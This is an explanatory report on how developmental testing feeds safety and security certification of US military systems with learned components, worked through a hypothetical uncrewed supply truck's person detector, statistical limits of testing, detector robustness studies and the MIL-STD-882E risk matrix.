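# Developmental testing for the safety and security certification of military systems that use machine learning

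## What do safety and security certification mean, and where does testing fit?

Developmental testing is the testing and evaluation that engineers and government test teams do while they are still designing and building a military system. They use it to find faults, measure performance and inform the officials who decide what happens to the system next. Some of those decisions are certifications, which are formal findings by the responsible authority that a system meets a stated requirement, such as being safe enough to use near people. Testing supplies evidence for a certification but does not grant it, and the people who run the tests usually don't sign the certification.

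In the United States, the Pentagon (officially the Department of Defense and, in its own recent documents, the Department of War) sets the rules for certification. The certification process was developed for machinery and for software that programmers write rule by rule. Some systems now also include a learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from machine learning on data, and evidence about such a part is harder to produce and interpret.

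A hypothetical uncrewed supply truck carries water and spare parts along dirt roads between a depot and a forward base. One soldier at a console watches several trucks and can stop any of them. A learned detector gives each image from the truck's forward-facing camera a score for how likely it is that a person is in the truck's path. When the score passes a threshold that the engineers chose, ordinary software applies the brakes. The truck has no weapon, but it could kill someone if the detector fails. The detector might miss a person crouching at dusk, or an enemy might have tampered with it so that it misses people.

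### Safety, security and their judges

Safety is freedom from unacceptable accidental harm. No system is free of every risk, so someone has to decide how much is tolerable. A hazard is a condition that could lead to death, injury, or damage to equipment, property or the environment, such as a truck's detector missing a person within stopping distance. Security is protection against deliberate interference, such as the use of a stolen password or the corruption of a software update. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs the later, operational testing of AI, briefly describes safety as minimising accidents, mistakes or misuse that could cause unnecessary harm, and security as minimising vulnerabilities "in contested cyberspace".

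Different authorities judge safety and security because the evidence differs. A safety engineer can try to estimate how often accidents happen by driving the truck at enough dummies in enough kinds of weather and counting the failures. An attacker looks for the one image, maintenance port or supplier that lets him in, rather than sampling at random, and once he finds it he can use it every time. A low average failure rate is therefore little protection against him. Judging that danger takes knowledge of adversaries, networks and supply chains that an expert on braking distances doesn't need.

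Safety and security overlap. For example, a patch on a jacket that hides its wearer from the detector exploits a security weakness and can cause a road accident. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), hereafter the AI test guidebook, says that when a model has a safety-critical role, safety assessors must also account for its vulnerability to adversaries.

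The main security approval also takes a different form. In an authorization to operate, a senior official accepts a system's cybersecurity risk and permits its use. The official concludes that the truck's remaining risk is worth taking, not that the truck is secure. The Department of Defense's general test instruction, *DoD Instruction 5000.89* (2020), calls the authorization "a necessary but not sufficient mechanism to assess cybersecurity".

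Accreditation is official acceptance that a model, simulation or dataset used to produce the evidence is fit for one specific use. It follows verification (checking that it works as its builders intended) and validation (checking that it matches the real world closely enough). A simulator of dry desert roads might be accredited for testing the truck's braking on those roads but not on snow. The official terms overlap, since the glossary of the AI test guidebook describes accreditation as an "official certification". The glossary also applies the term to the data from which a model learns. Accrediting such data involves assessing the range of applications and environments for which they can support a valid model.

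### One test result on its way to a decision

Suppose the truck's developers want to know how often the detector misses a person at night. They plan to drive the truck at a dummy 200 times, from different distances and in different light.

The work starts with the program manager, the official responsible for developing the truck. Under the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.98* (2024), the manager determines which certifications the system needs and when, and brings representatives of the certifying authorities into the program's test working group. The manager also appoints a chief developmental tester, who chairs the group. Because the representatives join early, a safety authority that wants tests with crouching figures or rain can ask for them before anyone books the test range.

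The group then writes a master plan that ties the program's main decisions to the data each one needs. The Pentagon's research and engineering chief approves the developmental part of the plan for the largest programs, while the individual service approves plans for programs outside central oversight. Under the master plan, the manager and the test team write a detailed plan for the night trial. Before any trial that could endanger people, they must also give the testers the relevant safety documents, including a formal acceptance of the health risk where it applies.

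A government test agency normally leads the trial. The contractor may run its own trials, and the chief developmental tester coordinates both. The working group records the truck's exact configuration and the actual conditions under which each piece of data was collected. For a learned detector, the record needs to identify the trained version on board, because retraining can change the behaviour that the trial measured.

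Suppose the test report lists nine misses in 200 runs, seven of them at one distance in failing light. Safety specialists have to judge whether the hazard is still under control given those misses, the truck's speed, its stopping distance and the soldier at the console. They may accept the evidence, ask for more runs or send the engineers back to fix the detector. If some risk remains after the fixes, an authorized official accepts it in writing, and more serious risks require a more senior official. Evidence about tampering goes instead to the official who grants the authorization to operate. The program manager has to set out in advance how cybersecurity testing will inform that decision.

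The official who controls the program's passage from one phase to the next decides separately whether the truck goes to the troops. Both that official and the operational testers can ask the program manager for the certification data. Before that decision, testers have produced the result of the night trial, certifiers have judged how strong it was as evidence, and other officials have taken responsibility for the remaining risk.

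Instruction 5000.89 makes this supporting role part of every developmental test program. The eighteen tasks it gives each program include assessing system safety, supporting "all appropriate certification processes", looking for cyber vulnerabilities in hardware and software, and supporting cybersecurity assessment and authorization. The lead test organization, however, has to support certification and accreditation only "when feasible", so if a program manager leaves the certifiers' needs out of the plan, the test range may not meet them.

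### Developmental and operational testing

Operational testing comes later and determines whether the system works for its mission. Under DoDI 5000.98, a government operational test agency gives a production or near-production version of the truck to trained operators in realistic conditions, including the threats it would meet in service. The contractor's employees may take part only to the extent that they would support the truck on a real deployment.

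Developmental testing gives engineers more room to trace the cause of a failure and try a correction. It begins while officials are still writing the requirements, and much of it takes place in a controlled environment. For the detector, a developmental tester might repeat one awkward approach fifty times with instruments on every cable. An operational tester would send a supply convoy out at night with tired soldiers at the consoles and check whether the supplies arrive without anyone getting hurt.

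A readiness review takes place between developmental and operational testing. The reviewers examine the developmental results and decide whether they qualify for operational purposes, check that the program has retired or reduced its known technical risks, and review the system's certifications, including those for safety. Certifiers depend so much on developmental testing because the operational test happens only after this review. Any evidence an authority needs to sign before the review has to come from analysis, the contractor's tests and developmental tests.

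Developmental and operational testing overlap, though. The Pentagon encourages integrated testing, in which one event yields data for both. DoD Manual 5000.101 also requires operational testers of AI to evaluate safety and security themselves, so new evidence about a hazard can surface after a certifier has signed. Not every approval has to be in place by the time of the review.

Interoperability approval has a later deadline. A system that exchanges data outside its own military service or agency needs a certificate from the Joint Interoperability Test Command before fielding. The truck would need one if it belonged to the Army and took its route from an Air Force network. Aircraft need an airworthiness certification, a finding that they are fit to fly safely. *DoW Issuances*, the Department of War's official list of instructions, dates the current airworthiness policy to December 2024.

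Directive 3000.09 requires separate reviews for autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Before formal development starts, a panel must verify, among other things, that the design lets commanders exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force and that adequate test plans exist. A second review, before fielding, examines whether the testing was adequate and complete. The unarmed truck does not need these reviews, but it would if someone mounted a gun on it that chose its own targets.

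### How the detector learns

Programmers could have written a rule that makes the truck brake if the sensor reports anything taller than a metre within thirty metres. In machine learning, developers use an algorithm to search for a rule instead. They begin with a model, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, or parameters. They give it an image for which they already know the right answer, compare its output with that answer, and let the algorithm adjust the parameters to reduce the error. They repeat this over a large collection of images. The result can be a detector that works well but that nobody can understand by reading its parameters. According to the AI test guidebook, vision models may have hundreds of millions of parameters, which generally have no straightforward meaning in terms of the problem.

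This method is called supervised learning because every example is labeled with the right answer. DoD Manual 5000.101 focuses on it as the most mature area for operational testing. The manual excludes reinforcement learning, in which a model learns a strategy by trial and reward, and generative AI, which produces content such as text and images.

Test results for a learned component mean little unless one knows which data produced them. The manual distinguishes four sets:

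- Training data are the examples from which the model learns. For the truck they would be road scenes with and without people. Developers may mix real and synthetic images, and nobody may use this set to evaluate operational performance.
- Validation data come from the same population. Developers use them to check how the learning is going and to tune its settings. (This is a different sense of "validation" from the one in accreditation.)
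- Test data measure the finished model's capabilities and limits. Developers and testers share them, so that both evaluate the model in the same way.
- Independent test data have no example in common with the other sets, and testers keep them from the developers. They include unfamiliar cases on purpose, which for the truck might be a person in a snow smock or one carrying a ladder.

The last set is kept secret because even an honest developer who could see its examples might keep adjusting the detector until it did well on them but badly on others. The glossary of the AI test guidebook defines an independent set more loosely, requiring only that none of its examples were used in training.

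Many AI systems do not learn. Expert systems chain together if-then rules, route planners search through options by a fixed method, and older grammar checkers apply a list of conventions. The guidebook groups these as "procedural AI" and sets them aside as "just software". Programmers wrote the steps in a language that people can read, the standard methods of software testing apply, and getting from a specification for the part to one for the whole system poses no special difficulty. Testing such software can still be hard, but the problems are familiar. In practice, the Pentagon distinguishes the AI that needs separate guidance by how hard it is to test. The guidebook directs testers to computations that are opaque to users, inherently unpredictable, sensitive to small changes in input or dependent on training data, and does not rigorously define AI.

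On the truck, then, the braking software falls on one side of the line and the detector that triggers it on the other.

### What the AI test guidebook covers and what it hands on

The Pentagon wrote the AI test guidebook for government teams who plan and run developmental tests. The guidebook is advisory and covers the data, the models that learn from them and the systems around those models. In *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, a presentation of the guidebook, Jordan and Sparrow (2025) explained that the Pentagon sets its requirements in instructions and manuals, and that guidebooks help practitioners meet them.

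On certification the guidebook is brief. Pentagon policy asks that AI systems be safe, secure, effective, governable, accountable, traceable and reliable, and the guidebook goes through that list. Safety and security get one sentence together, as "standard certifications supported by T&E" (test and evaluation), followed by directions to look elsewhere. A later chapter names the features of learned components that are most likely to trouble certifiers and matches each with a concern. For safety and cybersecurity the matches are these:

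| Feature of the learned component | Concern for safety | Concern for cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of training and test data | Coverage, representativeness | Data poisoning (deliberate corruption of the data), data security |
| Teaming with humans | How commanders plan to employ the system | No entry |
| Brittleness (very small changes in input cause large changes in output) | Predictability | No entry |
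| Robustness (avoiding unacceptable behaviour across all inputs and conditions) | Worst-case behaviour | Worst-case behaviour |
| Vulnerability to adversaries | Risk mitigation | Adversarial inputs (designed to make the component err) |
| Development pipeline | No entry | Supply chain |

These prompts are useful because a tester of the truck would learn from them to ask whether the training images include crouching people and who supplied the images. They do not specify how many trials a safety authority will want or what miss rate it will tolerate. The missing entry for brittleness under cybersecurity is also odd, because an attacker who makes tiny changes to an image to fool the detector is exploiting brittleness.

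The guidebook refers readers to a military standard, MIL-STD-882E, *System Safety*, for a fuller account of safety engineering. For AI-specific cyber risks, it refers them to Version 3.0 of a separate cyber testing guidebook, which was still forthcoming in February 2025. It is reasonable for the guidebook to defer to other documents here, because both fields have their own specialists and a second set of rules could easily contradict the first. But the word "standard" is hard to reconcile with a passage later in the same guidebook, where the Pentagon concedes that certifying AI-enabled systems "can be especially challenging". Jordan and Sparrow announced a second edition and said its writers needed more contact with safety groups, among others.

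The guidebook also relies on a new general instruction for test and evaluation, with the placeholder number 5000.DT, which the Pentagon had not published by mid-July 2026. The Department of War's list of instructions, with entries as late as 17 July 2026, still included Instruction 5000.89 from 2020 and no successor for developmental testing. The *Policies and Guides Change Log* kept by DAU, the Pentagon's acquisition university, shows no such instruction up to April 2026. GAO, the audit agency of Congress, reported in March 2026 that the Pentagon still planned to revise its policies for testing weapon systems.

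Parts of the old instruction, DoDI 5000.89, are no longer in force. In a February 2025 notice attached to its own test rules, *Capabilities-Based Test and Evaluation* (2021), the Department of the Air Force told its testers that DoDI 5000.98 had replaced all Pentagon policy on operational testing. The developmental half of the old instruction is still in use. The Department of War's new manual for cyber developmental testing, *DoW Manual 5000.103* (2026), cites DoDI 5000.89 as its authority.

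That manual gives developmental testers binding procedures for cyber testing, but they have no equivalent for AI. In July 2026, the Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications* listed an AI manual for operational testers but none for developmental testers. The Pentagon's developmental test office acknowledges on its AI web page, *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, that it has no formally approved policy yet, and it refers testers to the guidebook in the meantime.

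## Why does machine learning weaken what a test result can show?

A test team cannot try a system in every condition it will meet, so it tests a few and infers how the system will behave in the rest. A certifier who accepts the test report also accepts that inference. This kind of inference works well for the supply truck's brakes but much less well for the detector that triggers them.

### From tested conditions to untested ones

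If the truck slows at a constant 5 metres per second squared, its stopping distance in metres is the square of its speed (in metres per second) divided by ten. A team that measures 3.6 metres at 6 metres per second and 10 metres at 10 metres per second can draw a straight line between the two results and predict 6.8 metres at 8 metres per second. The true distance is 6.4 metres, so the prediction is off by 0.4 metres. The team could have known beforehand that the error would be no larger than this, because a straight line between two points on a smooth curve is off by at most h²/8 times the curve's largest second derivative (a measure of how sharply it bends), where h is the gap between the points. Here h is 4 and the second derivative is 0.2, which gives 0.4 metres.

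Test teams extend this idea to many conditions at once through design of experiments, a set of statistical methods for choosing a small number of test points and fitting a surface through the results. As the Department of Defense explains in the AI test guidebook, these methods assume that a system responds continuously between the points and that the scatter of results at the points limits the error elsewhere. Most physical systems respond this way, and engineers know where the exceptions are. An aircraft's behavior changes abruptly near the speed of sound, and two-way voice links get much harder to use as the delay approaches 200 milliseconds, so testers can place extra points near those values. For most learned components, no theory predicts where the abrupt changes will occur.

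A toy detector shows the difficulty. Let its score for a crouching person depend only on brightness, b, which runs from 0 (black) to 1 (full daylight), and let training have produced this function:

s(b) = 0.9 − 40·max(0, b − 0.48) + 80·max(0, b − 0.50) − 40·max(0, b − 0.52)

Each max term stays at zero until the brightness passes a certain value and then rises in a straight line. The truck brakes when the score is 0.5 or more. Many neural networks, the layered models behind most modern detectors, combine a great many such terms.

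| Brightness | Score | Does the truck brake? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.9 | Yes |
| 0.49 | 0.5 | Yes, barely |
| 0.50 | 0.1 | No |
| 0.51 | 0.5 | Yes, barely |
| 0.60 | 0.9 | Yes |

Suppose a detector comfortably passes tests at 0.40 and 0.60 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, scoring 0.9 each time. A straight line between those results predicts 0.9 at the midpoint, but the real score there is 0.1. Repeating the two tests a hundred times would not reveal the drop. If the drop is 0.02 wide, tests spaced slightly closer than that would always catch it, and covering the whole scale would take about fifty. The same spacing across five conditions, such as brightness, distance, camera angle, posture and rain, would take fifty to the fifth power, or more than 300 million tests. A real detector may not have such a drop, but two passes don't rule one out.

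The AI test guidebook concludes that comprehensive testing is "no longer feasible" for many AI components. The Department of Defense uses "comprehensive testing" to mean being able to describe the conditions in which a system will operate, interpolate between test points, and extrapolate beyond them. The department says more mildly on its AI web page that such testing "has become challenging".

### Five difficulties

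The guidebook attributes the problem to five features of machine learning, some of which are symptoms rather than causes. One cause is that a model's outputs depend on its training data. A person detector learns whatever patterns best separate the training images with people from those without, and its developers do not choose the patterns. If most of the people in the images wear reflective vests, the detector may have learned to find vests. Too many examples of one thing can also make a model report it where it is absent, an error the guidebook calls "giraffing", after models that report giraffes in pictures without any. A tester therefore needs to know what the training images covered before deciding how broadly a test result applies. Sometimes the government cannot find out, because it has no right to query the model on its own, let alone examine its internal structure.

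In the phrase "high dimensionality of parameter spaces", the guidebook uses "parameter" for both the adjustable numbers inside a model and the conditions outside it. The braking curve had one unknown number, the deceleration, so one test could determine it and a second could check it. A vision model has so many unknown numbers that a few hundred test results leave its behaviour on other inputs almost entirely undetermined. Each extra operating condition also multiplies the number of untested combinations.

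Opacity matters most after a failure. If the truck's braking software fails a test, a programmer can look for the faulty line and work out which other situations would execute it, but engineers have no such line to look for when the detector misses a dummy at dusk. Explanation methods, which estimate which parts of an image influenced the output, can sometimes help, but the engineers may still not know which untested scenes would cause the same failure.

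Brittleness, or sensitivity to small changes, undermines repeat trials as well as interpolation. A team can put the dummy back on the same mark, but if a cloud has moved, the camera delivers slightly different pixels and the detector may miss the dummy it found a minute earlier. Trials that look identical to the team can give the model different inputs, so the team cannot always reproduce a failure to study it.

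Finally, the size of a learned model's errors is unpredictable. Ordinary regression assumes that errors follow a bell curve. If a distance estimator had bell-curve errors with a standard deviation of 1 metre, it would be off by more than 5 metres about once in 1.7 million estimates. With learned models, extreme outliers are often far more common than that, particularly for inputs unlike most of the training data. A small standard deviation in a test report is therefore poor evidence that large errors are rare.

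### Average and worst case

The night trial imagined earlier produced nine misses in 200 runs, or 4.5%. Suppose the team drove 40 runs at each of five distances, and seven of the misses came at one distance. The detector then failed in 17.5% of runs at that distance, but in only two of the 160 runs at the other four, or 1.25%. The overall figure of 4.5% fits neither case, and it would have been different if the team had divided its runs differently among the distances.

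Engineers who work on physical systems also separate average from worst-case results, but they usually know roughly where the worst case is, such as at the heaviest load or the highest speed. A learned component may perform badly at scattered points within ordinary conditions. The AI test guidebook therefore recommends testing average and worst-case performance separately. Designed experiments may be enough to measure the average, but finding the worst case calls for a search in which each result guides the choice of the next test.

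Specialists use the word "robustness" for two properties. Some mean that small changes in input don't change the output, which is the opposite of brittleness. Others mean that the worst performance is still acceptable, which is the guidebook's definition from a mission perspective. The two properties don't always occur together. A detector that misses everyone in a white snow smock, whatever the light, is not brittle about smocks, but it is consistently wrong and so not robust in the second sense. Conversely, a truck with a brittle detector might still be robust as a system if a radar also triggers the brakes. Testers usually measure a model's brittleness by comparing its outputs on representative images and slightly altered copies, which would not reveal that the detector misses people in smocks.

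Developers can trade average performance for worst-case performance, or the reverse, during training. They choose an objective function, the numerical score that the learning algorithm tries to improve. A common one is the average of the squared errors. Four errors of 1 metre each give an average of 1, while three perfect answers and one error of 1.8 metres give 0.81, so this objective favours the second set although its worst error is nearly twice as large. Minimizing the largest error would favour the first set. Testers need to know which objective the developers used and which kind of performance the contract rewards.

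Simple accuracy, the share of answers that are right, can hide serious problems. If one image in a thousand contains a person, a detector that never reports anybody is 99.9% accurate. Recall and precision are more informative. Recall is the share of real people that the detector finds, so one minus recall is the miss rate. Precision is the share of its reports that are correct. Lowering the score threshold normally raises recall but also causes more false alarms, and the right balance depends on the mission.

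### What a clean series of trials supports

Random sampling does not require the smoothness assumption. If the toy detector's testers had picked brightness at random between 0.40 and 0.60, each run would have had a one in ten chance of landing in the notch, and 29 runs would have had a 95% chance of exposing it. A certifier who sees many random runs without a failure can therefore infer that failures are probably rare.

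Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a much-cited paper from NASA, set out the underlying formula. If a system fails on each input with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in n inputs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of none is (1 − p)ⁿ. To get a 95% upper bound on p, one finds the failure rate at which a clean series would be only 5% likely:

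(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If the true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, then 3,000 runs would all succeed only about one time in twenty. The bound means only this, and does not mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is lower. The third column of the table assumes that the team completes one run every five minutes, day and night.

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Time needed |
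|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 in 67 | 17 hours |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 days |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 3½ months |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 28½ years |

One miss in 3,000 runs raises the bound to about 1 in 630, and the team would need roughly 4,750 runs in total, with no further misses, to get back to 1 in 1,000. Even that rate is not very demanding, since a truck that encounters fifty people a day would fail to detect one of them every twenty days on average.

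*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows that, for an observer with no prior opinion, a system that has run without failure for a period t₀ has a t₀/(t₀ + t) chance of running without failure for a further period t. After 3,000 failure-free runs, the chance of another 3,000 is therefore one in two, and the chance of another 30,000 is one in eleven.

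The calculation also rests on assumptions that are easy to break with a learned component. First, the runs must be independent. A camera that takes thirty images a second collects 3,000 in 100 seconds, but if they all show one dummy on one approach, they are closer to a single trial. Second, someone must recognize every failure, which depends on correct labels. Third, the failure probability must stay constant, and Butler and Finelli note that testing becomes even harder if it does not. Retraining the model may change that probability, in which case the count has to start again.

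Above all, the runs must sample the conditions of use in the right proportions, and they no longer do once those conditions change. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a reliability figure belongs to a program in a particular environment, and in 1993 they knew of no way to carry one over to another environment. If a detector has 3,000 clean runs in daylight, those runs support a bound of 1 in 1,000 on how often it misses someone in daylight. But they don't rule out that it misses everyone after dark. If a tenth of the truck's encounters are at night, the only bound the runs support for all encounters is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 1, or about 10%.

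An attacker deliberately violates the same assumption, and also independence. If he knows about the notch in the toy detector, he can make the brightness 0.50 every time, which raises the failure rate to 100%.

### How far detectors fall in unfamiliar conditions

How much this matters in practice depends on how poorly real detectors perform when conditions change. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors to find cars, buses, trucks and people, using 12,424 images of roads in clear daylight. They then tested the detectors, without further training, on a second collection of road images taken in fog, rain and snow and at night. Their main score, mAP50, runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision and recall across all confidence thresholds. A detection counts as correct if its box overlaps the true box enough, and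 the four classes have equal weight in the average.

At night the score fell by between 50% and 63%, depending on the detector. In fog it hardly moved. But as *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out, a score of this kind does not directly give the miss rate at the threshold that a deployed system uses. Mahin and colleagues also reported recall, and for people the recall figures are less reassuring. These are the results for YOLO11m, the detector with the best score in clear daylight:

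| Condition | Score, all four classes | Score, people only | People missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 0.68 | 0.64 | 45% |
| Fog | 0.69 | 0.57 | 55% |
| Snow | 0.52 | 0.58 | 53% |
| Rain | 0.52 | 0.49 | 58% |
| Night | 0.32 | 0.42 | 64% |

In fog the detector missed more people, but its combined score rose slightly because it did better on buses and trucks. The fog images contained only 23 buses. The night average has a similar weakness, since it gives the 22 trucks and 57 buses in the night images as much weight as the 2,000 cars and 829 people. For the supply truck, the fall in the people-only score at night (35% for this detector, and up to 49% for the others) is the better guide. Mahin and colleagues did not test clear daylight images from the second collection, so some of the decline may come from different cameras and roads rather than the weather.

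They also checked whether the detectors' confidence scores matched how often the detections were correct. For YOLO11m and two related models, the match stayed close in every condition. This can help a system that acts on confidence, but the check covers only the objects that a detector reported, because a person it missed has no confidence score.

In a second experiment, closer to military use, Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues (*SULAND_v2*, 2026) used images of realistic replicas to test detectors for small landmines lying on the ground. They trained 35 detectors from nine families on images from Italy, then tested them on other Italian images and on images from the United States. They set each detector's threshold on Italian data and left it unchanged, as a user in a new country might have to. All 35 did worse on the American images.

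| Detector | mAP50, Italy | mAP50, United States | Mines missed, Italy | Mines missed, United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv12-S | 0.91 | 0.47 | 15% | 60% |
| RF-DETR-L | 0.88 | 0.80 | 20% | 33% |

YOLOv12-S had the best score in Italy, so a team with only Italian test images would have picked it over RF-DETR-L, which held up best in the United States. More Italian images would have made the estimate of the 15% miss rate more precise, but it would still have been the wrong figure for the new site. The American images differed in slope, viewpoint, distance and the appearance of the mines as well as in location, so the experiment does not show which difference caused the drop in performance. It also covers only one move between sites, and the drop for another could be larger or smaller.

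Lekhak and colleagues found that part of the drop reported for an earlier version of the data came from swapped labels for the two mine types in the American images. When they corrected the labels and regraded the same predictions, the average score for one family of detectors rose from 10% to 35%. A certifier reading the old results would have attributed that part of the drop to the detectors.

These miss rates apply to single images, and a moving truck takes many images of the same person. Misses in those images are not independent, because whatever hides the person in one image usually hides him in the next. If they were independent, a detector that missed 15% of people per image would miss someone in five images running only once in 13,000 encounters. Programmers ran into the same problem when they hoped that several separately written versions of a program would rarely fail together.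 Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. The team therefore has to measure misses per encounter rather than calculate them from misses per image.

### The same limit in ordinary software

A software engineer might object that machine learning has changed very little here, because conventional programs were already too hard to test. Butler and Finelli considered a conventional program that must have no more than a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. They calculated that a single copy would have to run for about 1.1 million years before its first expected failure, and that ten thousand copies running side by side would need 114 years. Fixing faults during testing did not solve the problem. For one experimental program, they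 projected that 23 bugs would have to be removed and that the last would take some 340,000 years to appear.

The smoothness assumption fails for ordinary software too. Littlewood and Strigini state that nobody can rely on continuity when validating a program, because digital systems jump from one output to another. On this evidence, comprehensive testing of complex software, in the Pentagon's sense, was never feasible, although the phrase "no longer feasible" in the AI test guidebook implies that it once was.

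Ordinary software has never relied on testing alone. The simple rule that makes the truck brake for anything taller than a metre within thirty metres has two jumps in its behaviour, one at each limit, and anyone who reads the rule can see both. A tester can place runs just above and just below each limit and be confident that there is no third jump at, say, seventeen metres. A reviewer can also compare every line with the written requirements and question any line that serves none of them. The detector has jumps too, but there is no readable list of them. Its requirement, to detect people, does not break down into steps that a reviewer could check, and its behaviour does not exist until training has finished.

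Littlewood and Strigini were cautious about how much this extra support adds. If a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, an observer with no prior opinion should put the chance of an eleventh success at eleven in twelve, far below the confidence that a flight control system needs. Proofs can contain mistakes, and they concern a description of the system and its surroundings, which may not match reality. Combining such evidence with failure-free tests helps, but in Littlewood and Strigini's analysis it does not close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

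In a later review of the debate, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) suggested that careful design and review are better seen as evidence that a program may contain no faults at all than as evidence that it fails at some particular low rate. Suppose that reviewers are 90% sure the braking program is faultless, and that if they are wrong it fails once in 1,000 runs. After 3,000 clean runs, the chance that it is faulty drops from 10% to about 0.5%. Nobody can start from a 90% belief that a detector will never miss a person, so the same 3,000 clean runs support a much weaker conclusion about the detector.

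The 90% in that example is invented and would be hard to justify in practice. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that the profession still collected little evidence of how well its recommended practices work. They also rejected the idea that one numerical limit applies to all software. Faster computers allow far more simulated testing than before, so the doubt shifts to whether the simulator is accurate and whether the check on each answer is right. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014), of Britain's defence laboratory, argued that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

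The objection is right about extreme requirements, because testing alone cannot demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion for either kind of software. The reply is stronger at the more modest levels that a supply truck might need, where reading and reviewing the program text can add substantial evidence to a feasible number of tests. Present-day detectors also have a more immediate problem than the one Butler and Finelli described. They fail so often that a few hundred images are enough to estimate the average miss rate roughly, but a tester can't learn from those images what the rate will be in the next country, and there is no program text that would help to predict it.

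### The empty entries in the certification table

Three of the twelve safety and cybersecurity entries in the AI test guidebook's certification table are blank. The blank for brittleness under cybersecurity is the hardest to defend, because the size of the smallest change that flips the detector's answer is useful to both authorities. A safety engineer can use it to judge how easily dust or shadow might cause a miss, and a security engineer can use it to judge how little an attacker has to alter. The table does prompt security testers to consider attacks, since a separate row on vulnerability to adversaries lists "adversarial inputs" as the cybersecurity concern. But a program that treats brittleness as a safety matter may never send the measurement to the official who accepts the cyber risk.

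Teaming with humans also has no cybersecurity entry. That is reasonable for a detector that nobody supervises, but the soldier at the console is one of this truck's safeguards. An attacker who triggers dozens of false alarms can teach that soldier to ignore the real one. The truck therefore needs an entry here, even though passwords, access rights and operator training are arguably familiar subjects that need no special AI guidance. According to the guidebook, most certifications include usability criteria, "explicitly or implicitly".

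The table has no safety entry for the development pipeline, the steps that turn raw data into a trained model. Other entries cover some of this material. The safety entry for data quality covers gaps in the training images, and the columns for accrediting data and models mention synthetic data and the choice of objective function. Still, the pipeline can create a hazard directly. An objective function that penalizes false alarms too heavily produces a detector that misses more people, and near-copies of training images in the test set make its miss rate look lower than it is. A safety assessor could leave such checks to whoever accredits the data and the model. When the Pentagon published the guidebook in February 2025, however, it had issued no official guidance on accrediting training data, and the services had published no procedures for accrediting learned models.

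## How does testing support a safety certification?

A safety authority uses a test result to judge a particular hazard. US military programs link test results to hazards through the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, which contractors must follow when their contract requires it. The current version is the 2012 text with Change 1, issued in September 2023. It has no guidance specific to AI, so programs apply rules for hardware and conventional software to learned components, although some of those rules fit well and others hardly fit at all.

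### From a hazard to an accepted risk

The process has eight steps. The program manager and the contractor write down how they will manage hazards, list the hazards, rate the risk of each, identify measures that could reduce it, and carry out the ones they choose. They then check that the measures work, get an authorized official to accept the remaining risk, and keep the list up to date while the system is in service. A shared database, the hazard tracking system, holds the ratings, measures, test results and acceptances for every hazard.

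Engineers have to consider measures in a fixed order of preference, from the most effective to the least:

1. Remove the hazard by choosing a different design. The supply trucks could use a fenced road that people cannot enter.
2. Change the design to make an accident less likely or less severe. Halving the truck's speed from 10 to 5 metres per second cuts its stopping distance from 10 metres to 2.5.
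3. Add an engineered feature that interrupts the accident, such as automatic braking.
4. Add a warning device, such as a horn.
5. Rely on signs, procedures, training or protective equipment, such as reflective vests.

For a hazard that could kill someone, programs should avoid relying on the fifth kind alone. The learned detector belongs to the third kind. A safety engineer would therefore ask whether a fence or a lower speed could remove much of the risk before asking for thousands of test runs. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) notes that MIL-STD-882E gives little guidance on which measures suit which level of risk, and draws on ISO 26262, a civilian road-vehicle standard, for support.

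Testing is used mainly in the sixth step, when the program has to verify that each measure is in place and validate that it works, by analysis, testing, demonstration or inspection. Under an optional task in the standard, the contractor must run tests wherever analysis or inspection can't show whether a measure is adequate, and must consider failures that testers induce or simulate. Optional tasks apply only if the contract names them, so a program manager who wants to see what the truck does when its camera freezes should include this one.

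### The risk matrix

A risk rating combines severity with probability. An accident is catastrophic if it could cause death, permanent total disability or a loss of $10 million or more. It is critical if it could cause permanent partial disability, put at least three people in hospital or cost $1 million or more. It is marginal if it could make someone miss at least one day of work or cost $100,000 or more, and negligible if it could only do less harm than that. The standard also has environmental criteria for each category.

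| Probability level | Example values | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (A) | 1 in 10 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (B) | From 1 in 100 to under 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (C) | From 1 in 1,000 to under 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (D) | From 1 in a million to under 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
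| Improbable (E) | Under 1 in a million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Eliminated (F) | Cannot happen | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated |

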